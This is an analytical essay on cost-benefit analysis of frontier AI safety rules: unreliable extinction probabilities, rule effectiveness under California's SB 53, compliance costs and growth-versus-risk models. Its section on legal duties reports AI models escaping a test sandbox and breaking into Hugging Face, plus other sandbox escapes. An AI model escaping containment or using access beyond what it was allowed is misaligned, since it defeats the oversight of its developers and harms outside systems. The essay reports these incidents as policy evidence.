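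That leaves personal judgement, but a forecaster's good record on ordinary events is almost no evidence that their estimates of tiny probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and their scores on those differ only slightly. Averaged over all events, the gap in the standard logarithmic score is about one ten-thousandth, while luck makes individual scores vary by thousands of times that much. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better, or about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

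So a forecaster could overstate the chance of extinction, and with it the value of a rule, by a factor of 10,000 without visibly hurting their record. This seems to me Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument. It rules out treating a figure like 0.38% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the true figure is lower. They suspect that it is, partly because people who believe in AI's power are more likely to work on it and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because they think those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. That principle determines who has to justify a policy, but not how large the risk is.

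A reader of the essay replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is also a forecast about something that has never happened. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

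They republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* and wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. They don't reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. They think forecasts of AI's performance or economic effects can be useful, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

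An essay in the Breakthrough Journal criticizes the same numbers on different grounds. Its two writers say they aren't AI experts, but they have spent years disputing predictions of environmental collapse. They want people to examine how a disaster would happen, and the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims. They think the debate should be about catastrophe rather than extinction, and mostly about people who misuse AI. As an example of bad reasoning, they cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly make enough greenhouse gas to end humanity. They ask why an AI that could take over factories to make the gas couldn't also use them to make more warheads.

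That is a fair criticism of one scenario, but leaving out extinction changes the arithmetic less than the essay implies. A nuclear war that killed a third of Americans would cost about $1.1 quadrillion at $10 million per death, a third of the loss from extinction. The probability, by contrast, can vary by a factor of thousands, and the essay gives no probability for the catastrophes it takes seriously.

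### Choosing a number, or a range

A government that won't pick a probability still has to decide whether to adopt the rule, and its decision implies a limit on the probability. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills every American. A legislator who accepts those figures and rejects the rule as too expensive is treating the risk as lower than 1 in 340,000. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly answer that the legislator may doubt the one-tenth figure or reject the whole method, but then the objection is no longer to the probability alone.

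The analyst can also test a rule against a range of probabilities. In the first table, a $100 million rule passes at all three probabilities, a $1 billion rule fails only at one in a million, and a $1 trillion rule passes only at 5%. Legislators could adopt the $100 million rule without agreeing on which probability is right. The case for the $1 trillion rule depends on the 5% estimate, and its supporters should say so.

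*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Andrew Lohn, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2026) proposes a way to express how much of the range comes from ignorance. For a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three unseen sides, the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, because the evidence guarantees one star. The "plausibility" is 4/6, because at most four sides could have stars. Someone who had to name one probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

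One group of people worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that the 25% could come from someone who is 25% certain of extinction and 75% certain of survival. It could also come from someone who is 0.1% certain of extinction, 0.3% certain of survival and has no idea about the rest, because 0.1% is a quarter of the combined 0.4%. For a rule that removes a tenth of the risk, the first person's belief implies a value of $85 trillion and the second's $340 billion. Lohn suggests that policymakers ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against a disaster, as well as how likely they think it is.

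Other industries set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that AI companies set similar limits but treat them as only one consideration, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies base decisions mainly on what their models can do, which is easier to test. It seems right to treat risk estimates with the same caution in cost-benefit analysis of AI rules.

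### Why the highest estimate dominates an average

When experts disagree widely, the average of their estimates can depend almost entirely on the highest one. Suppose a government trusts three advisers equally, and each gives a different probability from the first table. The average is 1.7%, which makes the rule worth $5.8 trillion. The adviser who says 5% accounts for 98% of that value. The middle adviser's estimate alone would make the rule worth $340 billion.

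Because the benefit is proportional to the probability, a government that thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average of their estimates. The high estimate dominates that average because no low estimate can go below zero to offset it. Even if the government gave the adviser who estimated 5% only one chance in a hundred of being right, that estimate would still add $170 billion to the value of the rule.

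Multiplying the three probabilities and taking the cube root gives a geometric average of 0.037% and a value of about $125 billion. But this method gives the lowest estimate too much influence. If the most sceptical adviser lowered their estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, the value would fall tenfold, and an estimate of zero would make it zero. No formula can determine how much to trust each adviser, so a published average should come with the separate estimates and their weights.

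### Pricing a defined disaster instead

Harford doubts that a single probability would help much even if it were accurate. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form it would take. An accurate total was little use to the company if customers were going to buy laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes.

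*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) combines detailed scenarios with the methods of insurance. It argues that AI poses a deeper problem than unknown odds, because analysts can't even list the possible disasters. Analysts also tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. The paper proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the teams repeat the process to identify disasters they hadn't yet imagined. Keeping the teams separate matters because people who have invented a vivid disaster may overrate its chances.

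The model treats disasters as random events, each with a random loss. In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss is the number of disasters per year times the average loss. This is the same multiplication as before, but applied to a disaster described in enough detail for people to dispute. According to the paper, requiring that detail should restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because an implausible story should get a low probability once someone has to spell it out.

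The US Treasury already asks insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers in hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one scenario from its 2024 data request, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137 explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries the caesium about ten kilometres across the city. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

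The terrorism exercise collects estimates of the loss but not of its probability, so copying it for AI would supply only one of the missing inputs. It also covers only losses that insurers would pay. A cost-benefit analysis would have to add the uninsured damage and the value of the lives lost, since the Atlanta scenario counts only medical expenses for workers.

The probability would still matter. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage and trillions in wider economic losses, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). If the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster is 1%, a rule that removes a tenth of the risk is worth $100 million a year. At 0.1%, it is worth $10 million, just enough to pay for the disclosure law in the break-even example. Some people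 in the industry dismiss such warnings as a campaign to sell AI insurance.

Underwriters may also lack the knowledge to price the largest disasters. Anthropic warns in its stock market listing filing that the whole insurance industry may not have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Scenario pricing therefore seems most useful for disasters on the scale of a large cyberattack or a terrorist bombing, where underwriters have some related experience. It is of little use for extinction, which accounts for the largest sums in the published calculations and would leave no policyholders to compensate.

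## How far does it depend on how well the rule works?

Expected benefit scales with a rule's effectiveness just as it does with the baseline probability of catastrophe, but researchers have put far less work into measuring effectiveness. Surveys have asked thousands of AI researchers how likely a catastrophe is, whereas the main dollar calculations rest on assumptions about how much of the risk a measure would remove.

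In Jones's model, whether spending is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. With his other inputs at their baseline values, his condition for spending nothing implies that any spending is worthwhile only if a full year's GDP would eliminate more than about 15% of the removable risk. If the cost runs for all ten years, that threshold rises to about 81%. Jones uses 50%, which is an assumption rather than an estimate. It is above the threshold in his own calculation but below the corrected one.

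Those figures describe spending, and a frontier AI rule needs an estimate of its own.

### From a legal duty to an avoided disaster

A rule has to get through five steps to prevent a disaster:

1. Duty: the rule covers the developer, the model and the situation that the danger comes from.
2. Compliance: the developer does what the rule requires.
3. Detection: the required work reveals the danger in time.
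4. Decision: someone fixes, delays or stops a model that would otherwise have gone ahead.
5. Harm avoided: that decision prevents the disaster, instead of postponing it or leaving another developer to cause it.

An analyst can estimate how often each of the five steps succeeds, assuming the earlier ones did, and multiply the five fractions to get the rule's effectiveness. A rule that succeeds 80% of the time at every step removes only about a third of the risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, shows where a rule can lose effectiveness.

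SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but this duty had a gap. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI tools, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack with their safety filters off. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Legislators had also narrowed the law before passing it, with an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly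 analysis.

Compliance is hard to observe. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is small for a company that stands to lose more by admitting a problem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that under a different kind of law, on disclosing training data, developers may rationally accept the penalty for silence when disclosure would expose them to larger liabilities.

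The best compliance data concern the safety frameworks in which developers state how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive public versions of these frameworks. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the material changes, the developer's own account did not identify which commitment had changed and in which direction. If a vague mention counts as enough, the figure falls to 30%. Developers left 70% of the weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

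These rates don't measure lawbreaking, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish a changed framework and justify the change within 30 days, but not to list each commitment it has altered. In addition, an AI model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the documents independently. Still, the results suggest that legislators shouldn't assume a published promise will last.

Detection can fail even when a developer complies. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Outside auditors might help, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that California and New York leave audits optional, while Illinois requires them. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could study the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let them. They examined 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities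 in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Employees can also raise warnings, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, and the Assembly's list shows that contractors lost it.

A disclosure law seems weakest at the decision step. According to CSIS, the state bills that became law were modest and mirror what the industry already does, while the strictest failed. Developers can easily comply with a law that mirrors existing practice, but it changes few of their decisions, and its effectiveness includes only what they would not have done anyway.

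At the last step, the danger may arrive by another route. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together when prevention fails. He proposes a public registry where these groups would file plans for specified emergencies in advance. The registry would mainly reduce the damage from a catastrophe, not its probability.

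### Two rules with invented fractions

A disclosure law and a licensing scheme lose effect at different steps. Suppose the disclosure law from the break-even examples also makes developers report serious incidents. Under the licensing scheme, the state sets standards, requires independent tests and can refuse or withdraw permission to release a model. California's closest move toward licensing is the set of recommendations Governor Newsom published on 18 November 2026. They include state standards, independent testing throughout development and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

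The fractions below are illustrations, not estimates. The benefit is based on a 1% chance over ten years of a disaster that kills a million Americans, with each life valued at $10 million. The costs are again $10 million and $10 billion a year.

| Step | Disclosure law | Licensing scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Duty: share of the risk covered | 50% | 60% |
| Compliance | 80% | 90% |
| Detection | 30% | 50% |
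| Changed decision | 10% | 60% |
| Harm avoided | 50% | 50% |
| **Effectiveness** | **0.6%** | **8.1%** |
| Benefit over ten years | $600 million | $8.1 billion |
| Cost over ten years | $100 million | $100 billion |

The licensing scheme removes 13.5 times as much risk as the disclosure law but costs a thousand times as much, so it fails the cost-benefit test and the disclosure law passes. Licensing would cover its cost if the chance of the disaster were above about 12%. The disclosure law's result is fragile too, because halving each of its five fractions would divide the benefit by 32, to about $19 million.

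An analyst should weight the fractions by each company's share of the risk rather than count companies equally. If nine developers out of ten comply but the tenth creates half the danger, compliance is 50%, not 90%. Multiplying industry-wide averages for each step can make a rule look less effective than it is, because a company that complies carefully probably also tests well and acts on what it finds.

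The chain also omits indirect effects. Information about one incident can lead to a better rule, as when Newsom responded to the summer's attacks by ordering agencies to propose stronger measures. In the example, if a disclosure law raised the chance of licensing by ten percentage points, it would remove another 0.8% of the risk, more than it removes directly. It would also add a tenth of the licensing scheme's expected cost. Counting both effects seems fair for a law whose supporters describe it as a first step.

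### Models that calculate the effect

Some economists derive a rule's effectiveness from a model of AI development instead of picking a fraction. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers an AI company that gives 50% of its computing power to developing stronger models, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Over 18 months, its AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. In the main scenario, there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during this period.

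A regulator then makes the company shift computing power from customers to safety research. Customers may lose services worth up to 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months. Raising the safety share to a constant 14.8% cuts the probability of catastrophe to about 58%. Starting with more than a third of computing power in safety and tapering the share as the AI advances cuts it further, to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come and customers give up less while the models are weak. If the risk starts at 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

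The rule therefore removes about 32% of the probability in the high-risk scenario and 45% in the other. The percentages differ because Gan assigns a hazard to each month, and the rule cuts the total hazard by almost half in both scenarios. When the total is very high, what remains still leaves a large chance of catastrophe. So an analyst can't apply the milder scenario's 45% reduction to a baseline probability of 75%.

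The size of the effect depends mostly on how productive safety research is. Gan sets that productivity so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, a judgement he adapts from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimated effect of the extra computing power therefore rests on a guess about the effect of a pause, and would be smaller if a year's pause achieved less. Gan also assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns.

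He also simplifies the legal steps. The model has one company and a regulator that can see and enforce how the company uses its computing power. Rivals matter only by limiting how long the company may delay. Real enforcement would be harder. For example, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but it based that estimate on best-effort labels for a single week. Safety research can also make models more capable, which speeds up the progress that the rule is meant to make safer.

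In Gan's main scenario, the danger ends when the AI reaches the expert level. If the danger continues, one of his fixed rules leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99.25%. He describes his results as a conditional scenario rather than an estimate, and he measures cost as an index of lost services, so his results don't give a net benefit in dollars.

A rule can also become less effective over time without being changed. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models people deciding whether a dangerous AI capability is worth the cost of getting it. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper to copy, so more people find it worth acquiring and the regulator has to watch more of them. Export controls and rules on access to cloud computing raise the cost, which delays the capability's spread but may not prevent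 it permanently.

For example, a control might remove 40% of the yearly risk at first and lose half its effect every two years. Over ten years it would remove about 13% of the risk, so an analyst who used the first year's figure would overestimate the benefit by a factor of three. Sytsma recommends using the time the control provides to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory materials, which can stay scarce after the AI model is easy to obtain.

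### Can a rule make a disaster more likely?

A rule that slows one developer may encourage another to try to get ahead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which companies compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Each company splits its resources between speed and safety, and the share going to speed rises with the number of companies. With enough competitors, companies keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster caused by a rival would harm them anyway.

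In this model, the number of companies determines whether limiting their resources helps. According to an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, giving companies more resources can improve safety when there are few of them. In that case, a limit on computing power could reduce safety. Licensing could help or hurt, since it might reduce the number of companies racing or leave the few that remain with less to spend on safety.

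In the same model, if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too instead of speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that may prefer to match their pace to progress in safety. If safety is too far behind, the leader races forever. According to Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. A disclosure law might therefore help by showing each company what its rivals can do, even if no official ever acts on the reports. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that a company may hold back its own product to learn from a rival's experience.

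Development could also move abroad. Suppose companies in the regulating country create 80% of the world's AI risk, and a rule cuts the risk from their work by 10%. If none of the work moves, the total risk falls by 8%. If 5% of the work moves to places where it is twice as dangerous as it was before the rule, the total risk falls by only 3.6%. If 10% moves, the total risk rises by 0.8%.

A recent episode shows how quickly foreign competitors can exploit a restriction. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Lawfare reported that the company withdrew the models for everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model and promoted it as free of borders. Lawfare argues that the timing was no coincidence, but Z.ai couldn't have trained the model in a day, so the restriction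 at most affected when and how Z.ai released it. The measure was also an export control rather than a safety rule, and the government soon reversed course, according to the Atlantic Council.

How many companies would leave depends on what a rule costs them. Few would move to avoid a disclosure law that costs the whole industry $10 million a year, but more might move to avoid a $10 billion licensing scheme. A rule that applies to every model sold in a large market also reaches developers who train their models elsewhere. In August 2026 OpenAI even asked California to add requirements to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may want common rules for reasons other than public spirit, because such rules reduce the pressure on each company to sacrifice safety to keep up.

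Open models are a harder problem. OpenAI's Chris Lehane says in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that they are only months behind the leading closed models. A rule that binds only the leading developers protects people only for those months, unless someone uses the time to prepare.

One reason Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024 was that its focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", KQED reported. If people think the state has dealt with a danger, they may spend less on protecting themselves. Officials who receive no incident reports may also conclude that nothing is going wrong, when the real reason is that the law doesn't require companies to report incidents.

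The objection is strongest against narrow rules, so one answer is a wider rule. Newsom moved in that direction in September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to propose outside evaluators and a "kill switch" for emergencies, measures similar to ones in the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Zhu proposes a cheaper and more specific remedy, which would require a company that changes its safety framework to list every change, so that readers don't rely on a promise the company has dropped.

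### Where a real number could come from

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether a rule works, but near misses may be common enough. Random Lengths News refers to dozens of recent cases in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. If such escapes happened 20 times a year and a rule halved them, two years of records would probably show the difference.

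Incident records would have to exist before the rule changed developers' behaviour. Newsom's advisers want companies to report more kinds of incident, which would raise the count even if the models became safer. A before-and-after comparison would make a successful law look harmful. Analysts would need to compare the same kinds of incident in both periods, or use events that outsiders can detect without the company's help. Even then, a rule that halves the number of times models escape test environments may not halve the chance of an engineered pandemic.

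Audits could supply the fractions for compliance and detection. California recently passed laws to create independent organisations that assess AI systems and a public registry of AI auditors. An auditor could check what share of its promised tests a company ran. Auditors could also plant known flaws in a model and record how many the company's tests found, which would measure detection directly.

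Comparing states seems less promising. Illinois requires audits and California doesn't, but both laws cover many of the same few developers. A company audited for Illinois brings the same practices to California, so its Californian users benefit too, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Comparing covered developers with those just below a law's size threshold would work better, although smaller models may pose different dangers.

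Expert judgement has to fill the remaining gaps. Experts would need to forecast a specific disaster with and without a specific rule. Asking about each of the five steps separately would also let analysts use audit results, as they arrive, to replace experts' guesses about compliance, though probably not their guesses about harm avoided.

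## What does a rule cost, and could it cost lives?

Developers probably spend millions of dollars a year on the reports, tests, auditors and lawyers needed to comply with a frontier AI rule. But a rule that delays AI could cost the economy hundreds of billions in forgone benefits, which are gains from AI that people receive later or never. Most published calculations about AI leave out forgone benefits.

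### Five thousand hours of paperwork

Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies with very powerful models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Rinehart (2025) divides that total by 15 to get 333 hours per company.

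Rinehart then asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate the hours for the first year. The estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. He ran the same test on two California privacy rules and concluded that officials systematically underestimate the burden. The results for the Commerce Department rule are weak evidence for that, since one estimate was below the official figure, one was slightly above it and one was more than three times as high. Nobody compared the estimates with the hours companies had worked, and a chatbot's detailed breakdown of a task can still give the wrong hours.

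Three trade groups also told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low, though their members had an interest in a high figure. Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 paperwork estimates and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

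The disagreement makes little difference to a cost-benefit analysis. At $100 an hour, roughly what California's officials assumed for a lawyer, 5,000 hours cost $500,000 a year, and Claude's estimate for all 15 companies comes to $1.7 million. The highest figure Rinehart quotes, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, is $815,500 per company, or about $12 million in total. At $10 million per life, a rule that costs $12 million a year pays for itself if, once every 800,000 years, it prevents a disaster that would kill a million Americans.

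Compliance costs rise quickly when a rule covers ordinary businesses. California's privacy rule on risk assessments would take each business about 120 hours in the first year, a third of the Commerce Department's figure, but it could apply to 52,326 businesses. The state put the first-year cost at about $207 million. Rinehart gives a ten-year cost of $4–7 billion, which looks like a mistake, because the yearly figures he quotes, $207 million and then $31–62 million, add up to less than $800 million.

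### What delay costs, and what it buys

Suppose AI would raise American growth from 2% to 3% a year, and a rule delays that increase by one month. Output in every later year would then be about 0.08% lower than without the rule. At today's output of $30 trillion, that is $25 billion a year, or $250 billion over ten years. Complying with the hypothetical disclosure law would cost developers $100 million over the same period.

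A disclosure law may cause almost no delay, since a company can publish its safety practices on the day it releases a model. A licensing scheme could cause long delays, because companies would have to wait for permission.

A rule's delay can also make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on when it comes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress in which a pause gives researchers time to learn how to make the next models safe. A month's pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117, which would reduce a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 72%. The benefit then shrinks, and from about the sixteenth month a pause increases the risk. By then the existing model is dangerous, so a pause prolongs exposure to it, and there is less future danger for new knowledge to prevent. If researchers moved computing power into safety work during the pause,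 the benefit of a month's pause at the start would more than double. Stronger models might also make late safety research more productive, which could reverse the pattern.

### How much risk is 10% growth worth?

Before he estimated how much to spend on safety, Charles Jones asked whether society should use dangerous AI at all. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) weighs very fast economic growth against the chance of extinction. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), sets out the calculation in two models.

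In the simpler one, AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that society uses it, and each of those years carries a small chance of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as:

**yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth**

Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly 6 years of consumption at about $40,000 per person. If the yearly risk is 1%, multiplying it by 6 gives 6%, which is less than 10%, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the result is 12% and society should stop at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

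The ratio matters just as much. His 2025 paper values a whole life at 180 years of consumption, or about 4.5 years of consumption for each of 40 remaining years of life. Multiplying a 2% risk by 4.5 instead of 6 gives 9%, and society should use the AI for a while.

As people use AI, they get richer and the value of a year of life rises. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being whether they are rich or poor. Society would then run the AI for 40 years, until consumption had grown 55-fold, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it would stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a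 total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, it would stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

The other model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth is much faster and the death rate may fall by half, but there is a one-time chance that everyone dies immediately. The table gives the largest such chance that society should accept.

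| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption doesn't justify much risk when γ is 2, because well-being then has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, a year at today's consumption is worth 6 and a year at infinite consumption is worth 7. Ordinary growth would eventually provide about half of that gain anyway, so infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 1 in 14.

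The value of longer lives has no such ceiling, because an extra year is worth having however rich people already are. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In his 2025 slides, Jones argues that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters. A society with γ of 3 would accept a 1.9% risk for growth alone, but it would therefore accept more than 25% if AI also halved the death rate.

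This reasoning treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones points out that many people would disagree and would accept less risk. The health benefits may also not require the dangerous systems. His slides raise the possibility of concentrating on narrow AI, such as tools for medical research. If narrow tools could deliver most of the medical progress, a rule that restrained only the most capable general models would forgo far less than the table's last column implies.

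Poorer people should be willing to accept more risk for faster growth. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. In the simpler model, the poorer person would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, and the richer one less than 0.8%. So a rule that well-off legislators consider prudent may deprive poor people, including those abroad, of growth they would consider worth the risk.

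Both models compare using AI with never using it, whereas most proposed rules would only slow it down. Jones mentions that it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered, but doesn't calculate how far the risk would have to fall to justify waiting. This can be calculated with his one-gamble model. With γ of 2, growth of 10% and an extinction risk of 1%, society should accept the gamble if the choice is now or never, but waiting a year is better if it lowers the risk to about 0.8%. If the AI would also halve the death rate, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk to less than 0.4%.

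### Why another model would turn AI down

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask nearly the same question and get much lower answers. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for humanity whether to build transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If AI takes over the economy, growth rises from 1.75% to as much as 40% a year if the AI shares human goals, and everyone dies if it doesn't. The next table gives the largest chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept, assuming 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

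| Curvature | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that starts out friendly and turns lethal later because nobody can correct its goals. With curvature of 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. With curvature of 2, a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction would lead the planner to refuse the technology at every growth rate they test, even if the later danger is negligible.

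They present this delayed danger as what distinguishes their approach from Jones's, but the two approaches give different results even when the only danger is immediate. With curvature of 2 and growth of 10%, Jones's society accepts a risk of 4.9% and their planner accepts less than 0.001%.

The two papers differ in the value they put on a year of life. Jones sets it at six years of consumption, which matches what Americans pay to reduce small risks. Growiec and Prettner measure well-being from zero at the lowest consumption that keeps a person alive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year.

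With a curvature of 2, that starting point makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion. Forty such years would imply a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $75 billion, compared with the usual figure of about $10 million. With a curvature of 1.5, the implied VSL is about $700 million. If today's consumption were instead seven times the minimum, and curvature were 2, a year of life would be worth six years of consumption, the same ratio Jones uses. Their formula would then allow a risk of about 6% for 10% growth, close to his 4.9%.

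So the refusal to build the technology seems to come more from the choice of units than from caution. Growiec and Prettner do argue for a higher value than Jones's. People can offset the risk of individual death by having children, but they can't offset extinction that way, so evolution may have made them more averse to shared risks than to private ones. That could justify a multiple of the usual VSL, but hardly a multiple of several thousand.

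Jones also suggests in his slides that entrepreneurs may not be very risk-averse, and Growiec and Prettner similarly worry that a few political leaders and company heads with an unusual appetite for risk will decide for everyone. If AI developers behave as if γ were 1 and the public's γ is 2, developers would accept a gamble that most of the people exposed to it would refuse.

### Do expensive rules kill people?

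Regulation can also cause deaths by making people poorer, according to *Important question*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Companies pass the cost of a rule on to their workers, customers and shareholders, who then have less to spend on things that keep them safe, such as home security and healthier habits. The article estimates one extra death for about every $75 million of cost, so a rule that costs more than that per life saved would cause more deaths than it prevents.

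A rule that costs $1 billion would therefore cause about 13 deaths. In the article's example, such a rule saves 50 lives five years later, so at that point it has saved more lives than it has taken. The article then argues that three-quarters of the money would otherwise have gone into investments that grow by 7% a year, while the threshold rises by only 2% a year. It concludes that after about ten years the lost wealth cancels out all 50 lives. But with those inputs, the deaths implied by the lost wealth take more than 30 years to reach 50.

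The evidence for the $75 million figure is thin. The article says estimates vary and this one is probably close to reliable, but it cites no study. Rich people live longer on average than poor people, but that doesn't show how many deaths a loss of income causes. Illness lowers earnings, and education may improve both health and income, so some of the link would remain even if money had no effect on health. The cost of a frontier AI rule would also fall largely on the shareholders of a few very large companies, who are less likely than most people to go without a smoke alarm because their income fell.

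We can check whether $75 million is at least plausible. If people buy safety at $10 million per death avoided, a $75 million loss causes one death when it leads them to spend $10 million less on safety, or about 13% of the loss. That share isn't absurd, but we would need evidence about how people spend their money to establish it.

Even if the threshold is right, it is a weaker test than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An agency that values a life at $10 million would reject a rule that costs $20 million per life saved, but the same rule would pass the $75 million threshold. An analyst also shouldn't add the value of the 13 deaths to the $1 billion, because the $1 billion already includes the safety that people can no longer afford.

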